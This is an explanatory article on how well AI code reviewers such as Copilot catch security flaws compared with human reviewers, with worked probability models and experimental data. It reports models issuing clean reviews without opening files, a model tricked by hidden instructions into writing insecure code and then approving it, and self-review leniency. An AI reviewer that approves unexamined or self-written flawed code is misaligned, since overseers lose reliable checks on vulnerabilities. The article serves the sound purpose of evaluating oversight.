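# How much oversight AI code reviewers provide on security-relevant changes

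## How code review works and what an AI reviewer does

In code review, programmers other than the author read a change to a program before the change takes effect. Companies and volunteer projects rely on code review to find defects. OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, considers it probably the best single way to find security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022).

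AI now does part of this reading. An AI reviewer uses a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text and code. It reads a proposed change and returns comments, a verdict (approve or block), or both. GitHub, a website where many software teams store their code and manage changes to it, sells an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every change.

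### From pull request to merge

A programmer might want to change how a company's website finds the invoices that customers ask to see. The programmer makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, edits it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edits to the main code. The pull request shows the diff, which is the lines that the change adds and removes. Automated checks usually start at this point, building the program and running its tests.

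A colleague then reads the diff and can comment on particular lines. The colleague finishes the review by approving the change, requesting improvements, or only leaving comments. The author replies, pushes further edits, and asks for another review. Once everyone is satisfied, someone merges the pull request into the main code.

Teams can make the colleague's approval compulsory. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can protect the main branch and set a number of required approvals, often one or two. GitHub then blocks a pull request from being merged into that branch until that many reviewers with write permission have approved it. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* specifies that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. A team can also require approval from a "code owner", a person or group responsible for particular files.

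One optional setting cancels existing approvals when the author pushes new edits. Without it or a similar setting, an author could get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. Administrators can also bypass the whole rule by default. The rule only counts approvals, so a ten-second review satisfies it as well as a careful one.

### Why dangerous changes can look routine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security rules. A security-relevant change is any change that can create, remove or expose a vulnerability, whether or not its author thinks of it as security work. A new login page obviously qualifies. The invoice change is less obvious. Suppose this is the entire diff, with the old line marked by a minus sign and the new one by a plus sign:

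```diff
- invoice = current_user.invoices.find(invoice_id)
+ invoice = Invoice.find(invoice_id)
```

The old line searched only the logged-in customer's invoices, while the new one searches every invoice in the database. If no other code checks ownership, any customer can now change the invoice number in a web address and read a stranger's bill. Yet the new line is shorter and valid, and the page still works for customers who open their own invoices. A test that logs in as the invoice's owner also passes. The author might sincerely describe the edit as "simplify invoice lookup".

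This is a missing-check flaw. Here the diff at least shows the deleted check. If the programmer had built a new invoice page and forgotten the check, there would be no deleted line to notice. A check can also be present but in the wrong place, as when code deletes an invoice before confirming who owns it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, mentions that an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks found access-control flaws in open-source projects. These flaws can let users do things without permission even while the software seems to work normally.

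Human reviewers may not be looking for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli surveyed 182 people with experience of code review and first asked, without mentioning security, which issues they focus on. Only 9 named security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. These answers are self-reported, so the survey can't be used to measure how many flaws reviewers miss, but the gap suggests that most reviewers don't think of security first. Some respondents also found it hard to spot security problems caused by interactions between different parts of the code. The invoice change is this kind of problem, because its danger depends on what the rest of the program checks.

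### What an AI reviewer reads

The amount of code an AI reviewer receives varies a lot between designs. *Grounded AI for Code Review* (2025) describes a narrow design, in which a conventional analysis program first flags a line of code. The language model then receives the warning, the reason for the rule that triggered it, and a snippet of code cut to fit a fixed size limit. Its instructions forbid speculation beyond the snippet. This should reduce invented claims about the rest of the program, but the model could not check whether another file protects the invoices.

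Copilot has moved in the opposite direction. Since March 2026 it has been able to fetch other code from the repository (the project's full collection of files) when a review calls for it, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). Since September it has also been able to build the program, run its tests and execute small scripts, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). An AI reviewer with these tools could search for the missing ownership check, or even log in as one customer in a test environment and ask for another customer's invoice, but it may not take those steps. Extra code can also mislead a model. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, identifies irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of wrong comments.

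Two details of Copilot's input are relevant to security. First, Copilot may skip some files. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a product update from November 6, places these under the heading "Files not reviewed", so a person who reads only the findings could overestimate what the review covered. Second, according to GitHub's user guide, Copilot takes the custom instructions that teams write to guide it from the branch that contains the proposed change. This makes new instructions easy to test, but it also lets someone edit the instructions that will guide the review of their own change.

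### How it forms and filters findings

Language models can produce a long list of possible problems, many of them wrong or trivial, so most of the engineering in an AI reviewer goes into deciding what to leave out. Some of this filtering is done through the model's instructions. *AACR-Bench* reproduces one set of instructions to report an issue only if the model is certain, and to exclude anything that requires interpretation or a judgment call, on the grounds that false positives waste reviewers' time and erode their trust. But whether an ownership check is missing is often a judgment call, because the answer depends on who the company wants to have access. An instruction like this could suppress the comment that the invoice change needs.

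Other filtering happens after the model produces its findings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a reviewer called Code Review that runs several AI agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves and discards false ones. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

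Pogorelec describes Copilot's three levels of effort. Lite runs four reviewers and publishes a finding when enough of them report it. Balanced uses three reviewers and another model that checks their work, and Max uses eight reviewers and a checker. The checker can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, one reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but the checker dropped the warning because another file already handled that case.

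Several reviewers can catch more bugs than one reviewer can, because separate runs find different bugs. On a GitHub benchmark of 219 proposed changes, a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement at the same budget of $3 per review. But if only one of Lite's four reviewers finds a subtle vulnerability, their vote can discard it.

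Teams can also choose Adaptive, which lets Copilot set the level of effort based on the complexity and risk of each change. GitHub's November 17 update, *Copilot code review* (2026), introduced this option in public preview. GitHub gives changes to authentication logic, the code that confirms who a user is, as an example of changes that benefit from Max. The invoice change is a single line that doesn't mention passwords or logins. If Copilot classified it as routine, it would get the lightest review.

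An AI reviewer usually produces a handful of comments, each with a severity label and sometimes a suggested fix, but it may produce none. GitHub reported in March that Copilot made no comment in 29% of its reviews and argued that silence is better than noise. That is reasonable if the code is sound, but developers can't tell from the silence alone whether the code has no problems or the reviewer missed one.

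### Comments, assessments and approvals

AI reviewers also differ in how much control they have over whether a change is merged. Those with the least control only comment. Anthropic's Code Review, for example, posts findings but doesn't approve or block pull requests, although a team can write its own rule that blocks a merge when the review reports serious bugs.

A reviewer can also state whether the change is ready, and every Copilot review now does so. This assessment does not count toward the required approvals, so a person still has to decide, but a favorable assessment may well influence that decision.

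An AI reviewer has the most power when its approval counts toward the approvals a project requires. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to give Copilot this power, which is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. If a project requires one approval, Copilot's can then be the only one.

An AI system's approval doesn't prove that the system reviewed the code. In Claude Approvals, a separate Anthropic product in public beta, a team writes a policy that sets how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a rule that allows Claude to approve doesn't start a review. Claude can therefore approve a change that no person or tool has examined, unless the team requires the change to pass a review first.

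### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a reviewer separates vulnerable changes from safe ones. The example below uses invented figures for a team that proposes 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain one vulnerability each. A vulnerable change counts as flagged only if the reviewer identifies the vulnerability itself.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
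| Vulnerable changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All changes | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 12 of 61, or about 20%. About four out of five warnings are wrong despite the low false alarm rate, because sound changes are so much more common than vulnerable ones.

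Precision therefore depends on the share of changes that are vulnerable. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were vulnerable and the reviewer performed as before, it would catch 120 of them and raise 40 false alarms, raising its precision to 75%. A test with unusually many vulnerable changes can make a reviewer's warnings seem far more reliable than they would be in daily work. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a reviewer that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the changes in the table.

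Pogorelec reports GitHub's figures for Copilot, which include 75% precision for Balanced and estimated recall of 57% for Lite, 61% for Balanced and 67% for Max. These figures cover issues of all kinds, so recall on vulnerabilities alone could be higher or lower. Recall is hard to measure outside a test because it requires a list of the flaws in the code. On live pull requests, GitHub tracks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether authors resolve the flagged issues before merging. Neither measure can detect a vulnerability that Copilot missed, because Copilot left no comment on it.

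### What counts as oversight

Security-relevant changes are reviewed to keep vulnerabilities out of the main code. The oversight an AI reviewer provides is therefore the number of dangerous changes its review stops that would otherwise have gone through, not the number of comments or approvals it gives.

When GitHub switched Lite from one agent to several, authors on average addressed 47% more high-severity comments per review. An addressed comment is better evidence than a posted one because somebody acted on it. But it doesn't show whether the problem was a vulnerability, or whether a colleague or an automated test would have caught it anyway.

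An AI reviewer can also reduce oversight. If Copilot approves the invoice change in place of a colleague who would have noticed the missing ownership check, the vulnerability reaches the company's website even though the change is recorded as reviewed.

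## How to calculate what a second reviewer adds

If a person already reads every change, adding an AI reviewer with 50% recall may cut the number of escaped vulnerabilities (those that pass review and reach the main code) by less than half. The AI may mostly catch flaws that the person would have caught anyway, and the person may read less carefully once the AI has read the change.

### The share that escapes both reviewers

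Let m₁ be the person's miss rate, the share of vulnerable changes they fail to flag (one minus their recall), and let m₂ be the AI's. Assume that a correct flag from either reviewer stops the change, so a vulnerability escapes only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning that knowing what one missed doesn't help predict what the other missed, the share of vulnerable changes that escape is m₁ × m₂.

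Real reviewers often struggle with the same flaws, so the formula needs another term. Give each reviewer a score of 1 for every vulnerability they miss and 0 for every one they catch. The person's average score is m₁, and the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, is √(m₁(1−m₁)). If you multiply the two reviewers' scores for one vulnerability, the result is 1 only when both missed it, so the average of these products is the share that escapes. In statistics, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. This gives:

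Share escaping = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

ρ is 0 when the reviewers' misses are independent, and it rises as they miss more of the same flaws. The illustrative figures below assume 100 vulnerable changes, a person with 30% recall and an AI reviewer with 50% recall.

| Who reviews | Vulnerabilities that escape |
|---|---:|
| Person alone | 70 |
| Person and AI, independent misses | 35 |
| Person and AI, ρ = 0.4 | about 44 |
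| Person whose recall drops to 10% because they rely on the AI, and AI, independent misses | 45 |
| AI alone, replacing the person | 50 |

In the third row, 0.7 × 0.5 gives 35%, and the correlation adds about 9 percentage points. The AI flags 50 vulnerabilities but keeps only 26 more from getting through review, because the person would have caught the other 24.

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never influence each other. Suppose half of the 100 vulnerabilities are obvious from the diff and half, like the invoice change, depend on what other files do. The person catches 50% of the obvious ones and 10% of the others, while the AI catches 90% and 10%. Their overall recall is still 30% and 50%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both reviewers miss the same 43 vulnerabilities, as many as if ρ were 0.35, and nearly all of these depend on other files.

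### When adding an AI reviewer makes things worse

Adding an AI reviewer lets more vulnerabilities escape if the person pays less attention as a result and the AI's catches don't make up for it. This can't happen in the table, because the AI there has better recall than the person reviewing alone. Even if the person stopped reading altogether, 50 vulnerabilities would escape instead of 70.

A weaker AI offers no such protection. Suppose its recall is 20%. If the person reads as carefully as before and the misses are independent, 56 vulnerabilities escape, compared with 70 without the AI. If the person's recall falls to 10%, 72 escape, so the AI has made the review worse. With independent misses, the break-even point comes when the person's new miss rate equals their old miss rate divided by the AI's. In this example, that is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%, so the AI does harm once the person's recall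 falls below 12.5%. If the misses are positively correlated, a smaller drop in recall is enough to do harm. The drops used here are invented, but the experiments described later measure real ones in people who review with AI help.

The comparison should also be made separately for each kind of flaw, because an AI reviewer with good average recall can still consistently miss one kind. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities from Airbnb's own code. In three whole-repository audits, GPT-5.5 opened the file containing a well-known unsafe way of loading data and reported nothing. If an AI reviewer never catches some kind of flaw, and the person's recall on it falls from 30% to 10%, missed flaws of that kind rise from 70 to 90 in every 100, whatever the AI's average recall.

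### What a clean review tells a developer

Developers usually see a review of one change and want to know how safe that change is. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose 1% of changes are vulnerable, and the AI reviewer has 50% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 changes, 100 are vulnerable, and the AI gives 50 of them a clean review. It wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 sound changes and gives the other 8,910 a clean review. So 50 of the 8,960 clean reviews are on vulnerable changes.

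A clean review therefore lowers the risk from 1% to only about 0.56%. The AI would need much higher recall to provide much reassurance. At 90% recall, with the same false alarm rate, the risk would fall to about 0.11%.

The risk left after a clean review also depends on the starting risk. If a change rewrites a login system and has a 20% chance of containing a vulnerability, the same clean review leaves a 12% chance, which is 12 times the risk of an average unreviewed change. A developer who treats every clean review as equally reassuring will underestimate the risk most for the most dangerous changes.

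### Why a deployed reviewer stays silent when unsure

A clean review would mean more if the AI reported every suspicion, but developers would then have to check them all. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighed this when it trained a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. They want the reviewer to post findings that maximise this quantity:

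P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth posting if the result is above zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that catching a bug now saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. If the model assigns a 50% probability to the bug being real, the comment is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes, so the model should post it. At 30%, the comment is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the model should not. The break-even probability is 37.5%.

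If a vulnerability is so serious that cleaning up after an attack would take 6,000 minutes, the break-even point falls to about 0.5%. On these numbers, an AI reviewer should mention a possible break-in route even when it is almost certainly wrong.

False alarms do more harm as they become more frequent. A reviewer that posted every suspicion with a 0.5% chance of being right would raise about 200 false alarms for each real flaw, and developers would soon stop reading its comments, including the correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms for much the same reason, arguing that people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. They also let teams adjust the balance through written instructions.

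This argument supports some restraint, but not the same threshold for every kind of problem. The instructions that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri took from Airbnb's production reviewer exclude any finding below 0.7 confidence, regardless of severity. For pull requests, the model is also instructed to prefer missing theoretical issues over generating noise. Under the assumptions in the example above, a threshold of 0.7 would be right for a bug that wastes about 23 minutes.

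In the Airbnb test, models that missed the real vulnerability a pull request had introduced usually reported no security problems at all. This happened in 74% of the misses by GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 90% of those by Opus 4.7. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri consider the instructions the most plausible explanation, because they strongly discourage a model from reporting a suspicion it can't confirm. But the researchers didn't rerun the test with only the threshold removed, and some of the empty reports had a simpler cause, since Opus 4.7 returned one without opening any files in 12 of its 40 reviews.

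### How often models make the same mistakes

The escape formula needs a value for ρ, and researchers have measured how similar different language models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

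In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had models grade each other's answers, and the graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version with known answers and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

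These similarity scores can't be used as ρ because they measure whether models give the same wrong answer, while ρ in the escape formula measures whether two reviewers fail on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation between failures on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among nine models from seven families, it averaged 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges with the same accuracy. A similar study of ten models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.21.

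Models' failures may be somewhat less correlated on code than on language. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.27 among 18 models on 63 hard programming problems. But all 18 failed on the same five problems. Pairwise correlations can't predict this kind of shared failure, so the formula shouldn't be used for products that run many reviewers at once.

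*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the closest measurement to code review. It tested two models on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so these counts imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.31 between their misses. The errors were general mistakes, not specifically vulnerabilities, and the automatic scoring could credit a comment that flagged the right line for the wrong reason.

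These results make the 0.4 in the worked example plausible but a little high for code. However, they all compare models with other models, while the example uses the correlation between a model and a person. People miss flaws for some reasons that models don't share, such as fatigue, which might lower ρ, but flaws that depend on a distant file are hard for both, which might raise it.

A second review by the same model adds much less than one by a different model. In one of Chen's experiments, errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated runs of one model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If an AI reviewer with 50% recall misses 50 of 100 vulnerabilities, then at these correlations a second run of the same model would leave 45 undetected, while a different model with the same recall would leave 35 or 36.

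Song's test gave a similar result. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude.

### When one model writes and reviews the code

If the model that wrote a change also reviews it, it might judge its own work too leniently. Separately, it might fail to notice a problem that it also missed when writing the change.

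In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judged identical work more leniently when it was presented as something they had just produced than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one setting, hidden instructions had tricked a model into writing insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve this code in the same conversation as in a fresh one. In a test of ordinary bug fixes, a fresh review rated a working fix higher than a broken one 99% of the time. When the model wrote and rated the fix in a single response, this fell to 89%, mostly because it overrated broken fixes.

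This bias came mostly from the model's own work appearing earlier in the conversation, so a team can avoid most of it by starting the review in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

Other studies also suggest that models' leniency toward their own work is a limited problem when the review is separate from the writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found that models rejected valid corrections to their own text about as often as fresh models did. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's more strongly than other judges did, but the preference disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style.

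Even in a fresh conversation, a model may approve its own faulty code because it misunderstands what the program is supposed to do in the same way it did when writing the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes this argument about tests, and warns that a second agent can inherit the misunderstanding by reading the first one's code or explanations. In the invoice example, a model might wrongly assume that another file checks ownership, state that assumption in the description of the change, and accept it during review.

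In the escape formula, this lowers the AI's recall. A model's code disproportionately contains flaws that the model overlooks, so its recall on code written by people is a poor guide to its recall on its own code. Trębacz and colleagues report evidence of this at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of known issues in Codex's code than in code written by people. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, partly because code authors acted on its comments at fairly similar rates. But those rates only cover problems that the reviewer noticed.

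A model can recognise flaws in its own code that it didn't avoid while writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this on 89 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven vulnerabilities. When asked to look for security problems, the models that wrote the code identified 70 of the 89, or 79%. This was easier than ordinary review because the researchers asked specifically about security and every piece of code was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

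Using a different model as the reviewer isn't automatically better either. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and correct their own or each other's solutions without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
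| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Each percentage is the share of solutions that passed all tests. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably but made Claude's worse. It fixed three of Claude's broken solutions and broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer that only comments can't directly break working code, but the results still suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence from the writer.

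When the same model writes and reviews code, a clean review provides less assurance than the model's general test results suggest. If the model's recall is 50% on code written by people but 40% on its own code, a clean review of its own code lowers a 1% risk of a vulnerability to 0.67%, rather than the 0.56% that 50% recall would give. If a person who still catches 30% of vulnerabilities also reviews the code, and their misses are independent of the model's, 42 of 100 vulnerabilities escape both reviews instead of 35.

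## Experiments on the vulnerabilities human reviewers catch

The calculations above used a recall of 30% for the human reviewer. In experiments where developers reviewed code containing a planted flaw, the share who found it ranged from 3% to 68%, depending on the flaw and on what the researchers had asked them to look for. The amount an AI reviewer adds to a human review could therefore range from very little to a great deal.

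### Reviewers hired to look for vulnerabilities

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small content management system, a program for running a website. The program had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, which let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, send requests in a logged-in visitor's name, or insert commands into a database query. None of the developers found all seven.

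*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, includes this experiment and describes the reviewers' overall effectiveness as low, with significant variation between them. Neither experience nor education correlated with how well they did. In a group of 30, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Still, a team can't assume that its most senior developer is its best security reviewer.

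Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Differences in how many real ones they caught may therefore partly reflect their willingness to voice a suspicion, as well as their skill. The makers of AI reviewers face the same trade-off when they set a confidence threshold.

A team can add reviewers if one misses a lot, but Braz and Bacchelli cite the experiment to argue that it may take several people to find one vulnerability, which could make manual review expensive and impractical.

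These developers searched a whole application and knew they were looking for security problems. In ordinary code review, a developer reads one change and usually isn't told to look for them.

### When nobody mentions security

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary review. They recruited 146 people online, most of them software developers, and told them only that the research was about improving code review. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines that let employees buy extra vacation days.

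The change came in two versions, which the researchers assigned at random. Both failed to check something that a user had typed in. Simplified, the flawed lines looked like this:

```java
// Version A: SQL injection
"SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employeeId + "'"

// Version B: unchecked quantity
cost = daysToBuy * pricePerDay
```

Version A pastes the employee's ID into a database query. An attacker who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID makes the query's condition true for every employee. This well-known attack is called SQL injection. Version B lets an employee buy minus five days, which makes the cost negative, so the company owes the employee money.

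Of the 80 people who reviewed version A, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed version B. Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to the attack scenario, because version A shows a familiar attack pattern in the code, while reviewers of version B have to think of the attack themselves. Participants' explanations fit this, as those who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had come across it before.

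The experiment used only one flaw of each kind, so it can't isolate the effect of a visible attack. The two flaws also differ in other ways, such as how often security courses cover them. But the flaw in version B is a missing check, like the one in the invoice change.

The paper's summary describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding the flaw (people who found it to people who missed it) were 52 to 28 for version A and 14 to 52 for version B, a ratio of 6.9. The share of people who found the flaw was about three times as high for version A as for version B.

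Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the misses. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, where the code handled a rare case wrongly, and 76 of the 146 participants found it. Among those given version B, 56% found the ordinary bug but only 21% found the vulnerability. People who found the bug weren't significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, so a reviewer who is good at catching ordinary bugs won't necessarily catch security problems.

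Years of professional experience didn't predict success in the researchers' statistical model, which agrees with the earlier experiment. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw, as were people who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing code.

### A warning and a second look

After the first review, the participants answered questions about their security knowledge. The researchers then told them that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

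| | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked quantity (66 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 | 45 |

The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity (13%). Many people evidently knew what SQL injection looked like but hadn't been looking for it. Far fewer could recognise the unchecked quantity as a vulnerability, even when they knew something was wrong. Some of them mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

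A few participants said instead that they had noticed the flaw on the first look but weren't confident enough to report it until the second. AI reviewers also hold back correct suspicions when their instructions require certainty.

Everyone who missed the flaw got the warning, so no comparison group reread the code without it. Some of the improvement could come from rereading, or from the security questions asked between the two readings. Rereading alone probably wasn't the main cause, because nobody found the ordinary bug the second time, though by then they were looking for something else. The warning was also always true. In daily work most changes are sound, and developers who got the same warning about every change would probably stop taking it seriously.

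### The effect of asking for a security review

A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran an experiment with the missing comparison group. All 150 participants reviewed the same 160-line change, which let users register for a website and contained two vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

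The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first got no special instructions. The researchers told the second that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instructions plus a checklist. One got a general checklist of 22 questions, which the researchers had condensed from a 78-item OWASP list, and the other got a tailored checklist of seven questions, all relevant to this change.

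| Group | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No instruction (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

According to the paper's abstract, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Counting both flaws together, the uninstructed group found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), and the three instructed groups found 127 of 234 (54%). The odds of detection were more than eight times as high with the instruction, but the share of flaws found was only about four and a half times as high.

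The improvement is still very large for a request that takes almost no effort. In the escape formula, the instruction alone cut the average miss rate from 88% to 46%. To get the same reduction by adding an AI reviewer to the uninstructed group, a team would need one with about 47% recall whose misses were independent of the human reviewer's.

The instruction to look for security problems also reduces the number of reviewers a team would need. Suppose a team picks reviewers at random from people like these participants and has them work separately. For a 90% chance that at least one notices MD5, it would need ten uninstructed reviewers but only three instructed ones. For the password in the log, it would need about 75 uninstructed reviewers or four instructed ones. The estimate of 75 depends on the only uninstructed participant who found the flaw, who worked at a bank that sent staff warnings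 about exactly this mistake.

The instruction might also lead reviewers to object to sound changes, but the experiment couldn't measure how often this would happen because every participant reviewed vulnerable code.

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*. They asked freelance developers to review insecure code for storing passwords and mentioned security to half of them. The reminder significantly affected how aware they were of security, but almost half of all participants still wanted to release the code.

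The effect also appears when people write code. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) had participants build password storage, and only 2 of the 20 who got no security prompt attempted a secure solution.

The task programmers are given can also draw their attention away from security. In *Write, Read, or Fix?* (2024), Fulton, Lewis and colleagues gave some programmers faulty encryption code to read and comment on, and gave others the same code to repair. None of its five security flaws made the supplied tests fail. The programmers repairing the code tended to focus on making it run and pass those tests, and identified a much narrower set of vulnerabilities than the readers. Code reviewers often see a change after it has passed its tests, which could lead them to treat working code as finished too.

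If a researcher tells an AI to search for vulnerabilities but doesn't tell human reviewers to do the same, the difference in their recall reflects the instruction as well as ability. In the registration experiment, the instruction alone raised the detection rate by about 40 percentage points.

### Why the checklists didn't help more

Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the instruction alone. The tailored list's result is especially surprising because its seven questions covered both planted flaws.

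Part of the explanation is that a checklist can show people where to look without giving them the knowledge to judge what they see. Some participants who missed MD5 despite having a checklist said they didn't know it was weak, and one had considered it a good choice. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or paid it little attention. But one participant who had overlooked the password in the log found it after reading the relevant question, and 32 of the 76 people who got a checklist considered it helpful.

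The groups were also too small to rule out a useful benefit. On MD5, the tailored checklist group did 7 percentage points better than the group with only the instruction, but the margin of error is about 20 points, so the true effect could be a moderate gain or a moderate loss. The two groups had identical results on the password in the log.

Every group that got a checklist also got the security instruction, so the experiment tested only what a checklist adds to that instruction. A checklist might help reviewers who get no other reminder to think about security.

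### Why reviewers leave security out

After the registration experiment, the researchers asked participants why they had missed each flaw. Those given no instruction most often said they missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. For MD5, the most common reason was lack of knowledge. An instruction can direct reviewers' attention but can't supply knowledge they lack, which may be why about four in ten instructed participants still missed MD5.

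A few people in the uninstructed group also said finding such a flaw wasn't their job. One assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

Braz and Bacchelli found the same kind of assumption when they interviewed ten professional developers alongside their survey. Seven of the ten, including one with a background in security, assumed that another team or another part of the software was responsible for security. Some front-end developers left security to server developers, and some server developers did the reverse. Two interviewees worried less because their code was for internal use.

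Assumptions like these could let the invoice flaw through even if two capable people reviewed the code. A developer working on the web page might assume that the server checks who owns each invoice, while a developer working on the server might assume that the page only requests the customer's own invoices. Each would be relying on a check that nobody had written. People could also rely on an AI reviewer in this way.

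In the survey, by contrast, most people agreed that they were responsible for looking for vulnerabilities during review. But the researchers had just brought up vulnerabilities, and respondents may have given the answer that sounded professional. The experiments are better evidence because they recorded what people did.

The survey also suggests that many developers have little support. Of the 182 respondents, 126 said their company or project makes developers responsible for security during review, but only 70 said it provides security training. Although 85 had a dedicated security team, only 21 said security experts review their changes. When asked what makes security review difficult, respondents most often mentioned a lack of knowledge or training. Some also mentioned time pressure, and one interviewee said fatigue and interruptions make it harder to keep the whole system in mind.

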